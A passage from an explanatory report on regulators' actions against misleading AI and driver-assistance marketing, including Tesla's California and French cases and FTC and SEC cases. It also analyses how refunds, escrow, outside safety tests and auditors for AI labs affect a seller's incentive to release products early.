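Tesla also said on its website that the features available at the time needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the claims without correcting them.

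Tesla tried to have the California DMV's false advertising case dismissed in June 2024. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla argued "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, let the case continue so that the DMV could present its evidence.

This argument was risky for Tesla. If "capability" meant a future ability, customers were paying for something they did not yet have. That may be a defense against a charge of false advertising, but it helps buyers who seek refunds because the ability never arrived.

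Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016 but had not objected for years. The delay does not make the names any clearer to customers, though it may have seemed unfair to Tesla.

### What Judge Cox decided

Cox heard the case in Oakland from July 21 to 25, 2025. The Benavides trial was under way in Miami at the same time (Insurance Journal, *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot*, 2025). According to Electrek (2025), the DMV wanted to suspend both licenses for at least 30 days and make Tesla pay customers compensation, in an amount to be set at a later hearing.

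In a proposed decision dated November 20, Cox found both names misleading, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. She did not consider "Autopilot" plainly false, but placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguous words to mislead people, because a reasonable person might think a driver using Autopilot did not have to pay constant attention. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally.

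Both sides could draw on survey evidence. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. That is a lot of people for a system that depends on an alert driver, though some of them may have understood it better after reading the warnings and using the car.

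Cox also rejected Tesla's claim that the sentence about short and long trips described a plan for the future, because Tesla had written it in the present tense. This reason is fairly narrow, since a company that wrote "we hope to offer this by 2028" might have won on the same point. The DMV's later summaries of the case quote the two names and the present-tense sentence, but leave out the future journey that it had complained about in 2022. The decision therefore only weakly supports the idea that California forbids companies from advertising abilities they have not built.

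Cox refused to order compensation for customers, including those who had paid thousands of dollars for FSD. The DMV had not established how much money customers had lost, and she thought it would be impractical to work out.

Cox proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days, which Tesla called "draconian". She thought that without this threat there was no reason to believe Tesla would change its marketing. According to Electrek, Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, builds about half a million cars a year, or 41,000 in 30 days. If we assume that each car sells for $40,000 and that Tesla keeps its recent gross margin of about 18 percent, those cars are worth roughly $300 million in gross profit, although Tesla could have built some of them later.

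### A reduced penalty

The DMV had the final say on the penalty. On December 16, 2025, it accepted Cox's findings but permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold, as California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains. Tesla had 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot", or it would lose its dealer license for 30 days. (The Associated Press and the *Los Angeles Times* later put the period at 90 days.)

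The DMV did not demand another change to the name Full Self-Driving (FSD). Its director, Steve Gordon, said the department had narrowed its focus to Autopilot because Tesla had changed FSD during the case (Roy and Kirkham, 2025, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*). Gordon was probably referring to the word "Supervised", which Tesla added to the name in 2024. If so, California's case may have contributed to that change.

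Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. On February 17, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla no longer used the name in its California marketing and would keep both licenses.

Tesla also replaced the $8,000 one-time purchase of FSD with a $99 monthly subscription, on the day the DMV's deadline expired. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* presents the timing as evidence that Tesla was redesigning its business around the order. The DMV had not asked for the change, and Tesla had other reasons to make it, including steady income and the target of 10 million subscribers in Musk's pay package. But the case may have made it less attractive to keep selling a package whose buyers expected a driverless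 car.

### Tesla's lawsuit against the DMV

In a complaint dated February 13, four days before the DMV cleared the company, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order. Tesla said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It argued that the DMV had never proved customers were confused about whether the cars could drive without a person, and that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing repeated statements that the car was not autonomous. Tesla wants to use both old names again, Petrow-Cohen (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*. The DMV said it would defend the decision.

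A company may sensibly change a name to protect a month of sales while it asks a court whether it had to, though Electrek considers it contradictory to comply with an order and then sue over it. Tesla also has a reason to want the finding removed, since lawyers for crash victims could use it to argue that Tesla encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

Tesla's strongest argument is the one about warnings, because a buyer who has read several of them is less likely to be misled by the product's name. The argument is weaker for people who did not buy the car from Tesla, such as a friend who borrows it or a second owner who never saw Tesla's order page.

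### France's order

French buyers had even more reason to complain. Tesla charged them €7,500 for an option whose French name means "fully autonomous driving capability", according to Electrek (2025), but EVMagz reports that Tesla had not activated the software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in France.

France's consumer protection agency, the DGCCRF, investigated Tesla's French subsidiary in 2023 and 2024 after customers reported it through an official complaints website. In June 2025 the agency ordered Tesla to change its practices within four months. Arab News' *France orders Tesla to end ‘deceptive commercial practices’* lists the agency's objections, which included false claims about autonomous driving, misleading information about the availability of options, and late refunds for canceled orders. The agency also found sales contracts that gave no delivery date or place, according to Insurance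 Journal's *French Investigators Order Tesla to Stop ‘Deceptive Business Practices’* (2025).

Tesla would have to pay €50,000 a day if it kept making the claims about autonomy. The agency justified the fine by citing "the particular seriousness of the practice" (The Driven, 2025). The daily fine equals the price of fewer than seven FSD options, so a carmaker that sold ten a day because of the misleading name would still earn more than it paid in fines. The fine would probably matter to Tesla mainly as bad publicity, or as a sign of larger penalties to come.

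The French order goes further than California's in dealing with refunds. Customers who cancel and promptly get their money back are no longer waiting for the product. But the refund complaint concerned canceled purchases, and the French order did not give everyone who had bought the FSD option a right to return it.

### Operation AI Comply and later FTC cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers of business opportunities, who promised that AI would help customers earn money from online stores. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the fifth was against Rytr, which made an AI writing tool. The FTC brought several similar cases over the next year, under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

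| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Money | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Its AI could do the work of a lawyer | It never tested whether the AI was as good as one | $193,000 | Notify past subscribers; make no such claim without evidence |
| Ascend Ecom, 2024 | AI-powered online stores would soon earn thousands of dollars a month | Most customers did not earn the promised income | Customers lost at least $25 million | A ban on selling business opportunities |
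| Evolv, 2024 | AI scanners would find weapons but ignore harmless items | They missed some weapons and stopped people carrying harmless items | No fine | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| accessiBe, 2025 | An AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | It could not | $1 million | Make no such claim without evidence |
| Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | It scored 53 percent on general writing | No fine | Stop the claim, keep evidence for new ones and notify customers |

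These companies agreed to settle, so no court tested most of the allegations. The sums are small partly because the FTC usually cannot fine a company the first time it deceives consumers. A Supreme Court ruling in 2021 also made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. But a company that later violates its settlement can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

In most of the cases, unlike FSD's, the sellers claimed that the ability already existed, so the FTC could compare the claim with the product as sold. Workado's detector was barely better than a coin toss on an even mix of human and AI writing, and no update would have made its advertised accuracy true at the time of sale.

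The FTC's case against Air AI, filed in August 2025, is somewhat closer to an advance sale. Air AI sold software that was supposed to replace human sales staff on phone calls, along with a chance to earn money by reselling it. The FTC says that some customers lost as much as $250,000 and that the company often failed to honor its refund guarantees. A refund guarantee makes an unproven ability easier to sell because the buyer seems to take little risk, but it protects the buyer only if the seller honors it.

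### The order that the FTC reversed

The FTC objected to a Rytr feature that wrote customer reviews. A user could enter a few words and get a detailed review full of invented facts, which might then mislead shoppers. The case was unusual because the FTC did not accuse the company of exaggerating what its AI could do. In its 2024 settlement, Rytr agreed not to sell any service dedicated to generating reviews.

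The FTC canceled this order in December 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. The agency now said the facts in its complaint did not show a violation of the law, and that the order restricted a useful tool because some people might misuse it. Two Republican commissioners had made similar objections in 2024, so the reversal was partly due to a change in who controlled the agency.

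The FTC brought the Workado and Air AI cases in the same year as the reversal, so the reversal does not suggest that it will tolerate false claims about AI. But of the five original cases, Rytr's had most directly restricted what an AI product could do. A company that expects the FTC to look only at its advertising has less reason to worry about the product itself.

### Presto and Nate

The SEC has brought cases over two companies that it says sold people's work as the work of AI and hid this from investors.

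Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. The company, then listed on Nasdaq, said the system removed the need for people to take orders. In January 2025, the SEC issued an order finding that the vast majority of orders going through Presto's own version needed human help. For a time, Presto had also failed to tell investors that another company owned and ran the speech recognition in its installed units. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again but did not fine it, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

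In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million from investors for the app, which was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. The SEC and prosecutors alleged that the app completed essentially none of its purchases automatically, and that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand. Nate ran out of money in 2023, and prosecutors say its investors lost nearly everything. The SEC asked the court for penalties, repayment of any improper gains, and a ban on Saniger running a public company.

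| | Presto | Nate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI took orders without people | AI completed purchases without people |
| Reality, according to the SEC | People helped with most orders | People entered nearly all of them |
| Money | No fine | More than $42 million raised from investors |
| Remedy | An order not to repeat the violations | Penalties, repayment and a ban sought from the court |

In both cases, customers could get the meal or pair of shoes they wanted. Investors cared whether software or people did the work because it determined how the company could grow. Software can serve more restaurants at little extra cost, but a company that relies on people must keep hiring as it grows.

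Once investors learn about human stand-ins, a company may explain what they do, as 1X did with its robot's operators, or it may remove them quickly to prove that the AI is real. Removing them quickly would do little harm at a drive-through, where the worst likely result is a wrong order, but it could be dangerous with a robot that carries boiling water.

### What each remedy does to the release decision

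| Remedy | Example | What the seller owes earlier buyers | Further advance sales | Likely effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new name or description | Tesla in California | Unchanged | Can continue | Little, though users may be more careful |
| Refunds or cancellation | Evolv's school contracts | Less, for those who leave | Can continue | Less pressure to deliver, if the refund does not depend on a date |
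| A ban on selling | Ascend Ecom | Unchanged unless the order also covers refunds | Stop | Removes new obligations, but leaves old ones |
| Evidence before a claim | DoNotPay, Workado | Unchanged | Harder to advertise | More testing, if the company wants to keep the claim |

Renaming a product is easy, and it changes neither the software nor the money the company has already collected. After Tesla added "Supervised" to FSD's name, it still owed people who bought FSD in 2019 everything it had owed them before. The new name mostly limits what future customers can say they were promised.

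Refunds can increase or remove the pressure to release an unfinished product, depending on how the regulator sets them up. Suppose a company has taken $1,000 each from 10,000 customers. If it must repay them only if it misses a deadline, waiting costs it $10 million, which adds to *c*, the extra cost of delay. If the regulator instead orders it to repay the same $10 million immediately, whether or not it meets the deadline, delay no longer changes what it owes and *c* falls to zero.

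The sales ban on Ascend's operators similarly gives them no reason to rush out a better product, because launching one would not end the ban. A ban that lasted until the promised ability worked would protect new buyers, but it would also give the company a reason to declare the ability finished. California avoided this problem with Tesla, perhaps unintentionally, because Tesla could satisfy the DMV by changing its marketing.

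There is no public evidence that any of these orders changed a company's safety threshold. Tesla kept selling FSD throughout the California case. According to Roy and Kirkham, it was also running an unsupervised version at some factories to move new cars to the delivery lots. The DMV's announcements did not require a lower crash rate or a new test before Tesla released the next version.

The DMV can stop a release with its other powers. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports that it acted against Cruise, General Motors' self-driving business, in 2023. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The misleading account in that case was given to the regulator rather than to customers. The DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars because they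 needed a permit, while Tesla needs no such permit for a system that a person supervises.

According to Tesla's disclosures to investors, Tesla owners asked a federal judge in 2023 to make the company stop selling Full Self-Driving and switch it off in customers' cars. This was a much stronger remedy than any regulator had ordered, and the judge refused it. The order would have ended the supposed danger immediately, but it would also have taken away a feature that many people had paid for and liked.

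The FTC's case against Evolv shows that regulators can restrict a company's claims about a product without regulating its safety settings. In October 2022 an Evolv scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. The school then made its scanners more sensitive, and according to the FTC, half of their alarms were false. A more sensitive scanner catches more knives but also stops more students carrying laptops, so someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. The FTC's settlement two years later forbade unsupported claims about the scanners and let some schools leave their contracts, but it set no limit on how many knives a scanner may miss.

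Requiring a company to have evidence for its claims does not necessarily prevent an unsafe release. DoNotPay can no longer say its AI performs like a lawyer unless it has tested this, but it could still sell the same untested AI under a more modest description.

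## Contract terms and rules that separate payment from release

Regulators' orders against companies such as Tesla and DoNotPay mostly changed what the companies could say, but contract terms and some laws can change what a company loses by delaying a release. In the release model, a seller will give up a safety gain of up to (*B* + *c*) / *L*, where *B* is the ordinary profit lost by waiting, *c* is the extra cost of waiting that comes from the obligation, and *L* is the seller's own loss from a serious failure. A good contract keeps *c* small without letting the seller keep the money and never finish the product.

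### What each contract term does

Suppose again that a serious failure would cost the seller $2 billion and that waiting a quarter costs it $20 million in ordinary profit. Its customers have paid $40 million in advance. The table keeps *B* at $20 million throughout, although it would probably be lower once many likely buyers had paid. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Term | *c* for one quarter's delay | Safety gain forgone | Main weakness |
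|---|---|---|---|
| No refund and no date | About $0 | Up to 1 point | The seller may never deliver |
| Payment only after an outside safety test | About $0 | Up to 1 point | Everything depends on the tester |
| Money held by a third party until delivery | $1 million in financing costs | Up to 1.05 points | The seller must pay for development some other way |
| Deposit refundable at any time | $4 million, if a tenth of customers cancel | Up to 1.2 points | The seller may have spent the money |
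| Refund of 5 percent for each month of delay | $6 million | Up to 1.3 points | Buyers wait a long time for full repayment |
| Automatic full refund after a date | $40 million | Up to 3 points | The seller has a strong reason to release something |

An automatic refund protects buyers best, because they get their money back without having to sue. But it also makes the seller willing to give up three times as much safety as a seller who owes no refunds. FSD's original terms gave buyers too little protection, because they set no date and gave no clear right to a refund. Spreading the refund over many months is a compromise, because whether the company loses $40 million then no longer depends on a single week.

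In escrow, a bank or other third party holds the money until delivery. This has the same weakness as deferred payments in crowdfunding. A startup short of cash can collect the $40 million by switching the feature on too soon, unless the contract's definition of delivery includes safety.

Making payment depend on an outside safety test solves this problem. The seller earns none of the prepaid money from a release that fails the test, so releasing early saves it nothing and *c* is close to zero.

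Managers' own pay can give them a reason to rush a release even when the customer contract does not. A manager might get a $1 million bonus if the product launches by December 31, but lose $5 million in pay and future work after a serious failure. Most managers care about more than money, but if she considered only her own, she would launch on time even if doing so raised the chance of a serious failure by up to 20 percentage points. Her employer could instead pay the bonus three years after the launch, whenever that happens, and cancel it if there is a serious failure. She would then have much less reason to hurry and slightly more to lose from a failure.

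### A refund deadline that stops for testing

A contract can combine escrow, a deadline and an outside test. Take the same product as before, whose risk of a serious failure falls from 8 percent today to 4 percent after one quarter's work and 2 percent after two. The contract has five terms:

- A bank holds the customers' $40 million.
- The seller has two quarters to submit the product to an independent laboratory.
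- The laboratory passes the product only if it puts the chance of a serious failure at 2 percent or less.
- The deadline stops during the test, for at most one quarter.
- If the product fails, the seller has one more quarter to repair it and try again. After a second failure, or if the seller misses a deadline, the bank repays the customers.

A seller that lost $40 million in every quarter of delay would release the product at a risk of 4 percent. Under this contract, releasing at that point would not save the $40 million. Another quarter of work would cost the seller only $20 million in ordinary profit, and would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth $40 million to it. The seller therefore keeps working and submits the product at the end of the second quarter.

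The test then takes another quarter. If the deadline kept running, the seller would owe refunds because the laboratory was careful, and would press it to finish quickly. Pausing the deadline removes that pressure. The seller also can't abandon the project and keep the money, as it could if payments were undated and non-refundable.

The contract moves some of the pressure onto the laboratory, whose verdict is now worth $40 million to the seller. Someone other than the seller should therefore choose the laboratory, which should earn the same fee whether the product passes or fails. The seller should also pay for each test, so that it has less reason to submit a hopeless product just to stop the deadline from running.

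Measuring the risk is harder. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years. The equivalent figure for injuries is about 3.9 million injury-free miles. A laboratory would have to rely on less serious crashes, near misses and simulations, so its estimate of 2 percent could easily be wrong.

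A private contract also protects only the people who sign it. Unless the contract forbids all early releases, the seller could sell an untested version to other customers. Others at risk, such as pedestrians, have no contract with the seller.

### The US rule on late deliveries

The United States has had a refund rule for goods ordered remotely since 1975. The FTC's *Mail or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule* (2014) extended it to all internet orders. The refund rule was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *§ 435.1*.

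A seller must have a reasonable basis for any shipping date it gives. If it gives none, it must reasonably expect to ship within 30 days. A seller that is going to be late must tell the customer and offer a refund. If the new date is no more than 30 days after the old one, the seller may treat a customer's silence as agreement. For a longer or indefinite delay, the seller must cancel the order and return the money unless the customer agrees to wait. The FTC's guide for businesses puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

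It can matter a great deal whether a customer's silence counts as cancelling or as agreeing to a delay. Suppose customers have paid $40 million for a product that will be a quarter late. A tenth of them cancel and another 40 percent never reply. If silence counts as cancelling, the seller must refund half the money, so *c* is $20 million and the seller will give up to 2 points of safety. If silence counted as agreement, the seller would refund only $4 million and give up at most 1.2 points.

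The rule probably covers AI gadgets such as Rabbit's R1, which are ordinary goods that people order online. It may also cover 1X's robot, because a partial payment can complete an order, although 1X could argue that a $200 deposit only reserves a place in the queue. But a company meets its shipping date by sending the device, even if the main AI feature is missing, so the rule discourages delay whether or not the device is ready.

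The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise* (2022) probably does not cover a feature like Tesla's FSD. The rule applies when a buyer "has ordered merchandise", and the FTC's guide excludes services. The rule also defines shipment as physically handing the goods to a carrier, which never happens with an over-the-air update. A seller that ships only part of an order must refund the rest, so a buyer could argue that the software was an unshipped part of a car order. Tesla would presumably answer that it shipped the whole car and that the software is not merchandise.

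If the rule did cover such features, Tesla would have had to ask FSD buyers after 30 days whether they wanted to keep waiting, because its written offer gave no date. Those who agreed to an indefinite delay could have canceled at any time until Tesla delivered. Their payments would have become refundable deposits, which put much less pressure on a seller than a refund deadline does. Tesla could not have offered them credit toward another purchase instead of a refund, such as the discount on a new car it proposed for HW3 owners.

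### Rules on selling driving automation

California, Britain and China have rules about how companies may sell driving automation. These rules mostly limit new advance payments, because a company that can't call a car self-driving will find it harder to charge for self-driving in advance. They do little about money companies have already collected.

Since January 2023, California law has barred carmakers and dealers from naming or describing a driver-assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous or that the feature has functions it lacks. They must also explain the feature's limits when they sell a new car with it or add it through an update. The statements in the DMV's case against Tesla were made before this law applied. A company can probably still sell a future ability if it describes that ability separately and says clearly that it doesn't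 exist yet, so the law reduces *c* only if honest descriptions lead fewer people to pay early.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 connects marketing to a safety standard. It lets ministers reserve certain terms for vehicles the government has authorized as self-driving, and makes it an offense to use those terms to promote other cars to drivers. It also forbids marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The principles for authorizing vehicles must aim to ensure that they are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

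The British government consulted in 2025 on which terms to reserve, including "self-driving" and "driverless", and planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027. Under that timetable, the restrictions were still pending in late 2026. Once they take effect, a company might still take money for self-driving that it will provide "if the government authorizes it". Tesla's 2016 promise also depended on approval, but Tesla set its own standard for validation. A British seller would have to meet a standard set by others, although it would still choose when to apply for authorization.

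China regulates carmakers' software updates as well as their advertising. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to test over-the-air updates thoroughly and file them with the authorities before release, and banned exaggerated claims about driver assistance. That April, weeks after three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car's driver assistance, the ministry told carmakers to send updates less often and not to test unfinished systems on customers. It later published a draft safety standard for driver assistance that it planned to apply from 2027.

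A ban like China's would have prevented Tesla's public beta test, however many buyers were waiting. It is stronger than a rule about names because it stops a company from meeting an overdue promise by letting customers try an unfinished version. But a carmaker that must file its updates and send fewer of them may also be slower to fix a dangerous fault. China partly addresses this by letting companies send urgent fixes through its recall procedure.

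### Outside auditors for AI labs

Escrow would do little for a frontier AI lab that gets most of its early money from investors. An outside check could help more, if it did not depend on the lab's need to launch. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

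The accord had no dates until December 3, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So some auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check are finished. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

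None of the published commitments requires a lab to get its auditor's approval before it releases a model, so hiring an auditor leaves *c* unchanged. An auditor could still find a danger that the lab had missed, which would show that another quarter's work was worth more than its managers thought. A written warning could also increase *L*, because a court may punish a company more heavily for ignoring one. If a failure does $2 billion of harm and the lab expects to pay for half of it instead of a quarter, the safety gain it is willing to forgo falls from 4 points to 2. The warning has this effect only if someone outside the lab eventually sees it.

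Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. An audit of how a lab stores its passwords could meet the commitment but give little evidence about whether the lab's next model is safe to release.

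Anthropic had already arranged for outside evaluation when it signed. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture will work inside the lab with about as much access as an employee. They can watch a model during training and talk to the people who decide how to deploy it, which should help them find problems well before a launch date. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

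Anthropic will also pay for the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says money from a common pool or the government would be better, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has business with Anthropic to protect, although a large customer also has good reason to want the models to be safe.

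Experimental evidence suggests that who pays an auditor affects how truthfully the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The result also may not carry over fully to AI, because judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke.

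AI labs could set up something similar. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers. The companies that authority oversees also fund it, but they can't replace it after a bad report. Better funding would not solve every problem. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

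### Less early money and slower access

The main objection to requiring escrow is that many companies take advance payments because they need the money to build the product. If they can't spend it, some useful products will never exist. Large companies could pay for development themselves, so the rule would favor Tesla or Apple over a small competitor.

Strausz's crowdfunding proposal would reduce this problem by giving the entrepreneur only the development money at first. Florida has a similar arrangement for unbuilt flats. A developer must keep deposits of up to 10 percent of the price in escrow, but may spend anything above that on construction if the contract allows it. These arrangements are riskier with AI because an AI company may spend all the development money and still not know how to make the product work, whereas a builder knows roughly what a block of flats will cost.

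Outside testing also delays products that would help people. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to Newsday. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after the industry objected, PPC Land reports. The extra 60 days would cost the company in the example about $13 million in ordinary profit, which would be worth it to the company only if the delay cut the chance of a serious failure by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

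That calculation leaves out the users, who may lose more from the delay than the seller does. If a driving system would prevent 400 serious injuries a year, holding it back for three months would allow about 100 of them to happen. A test that takes that long should therefore be expected to prevent more than 100. A tester could reduce the harm from delay by approving the system first for the roads or tasks where the evidence is already good.
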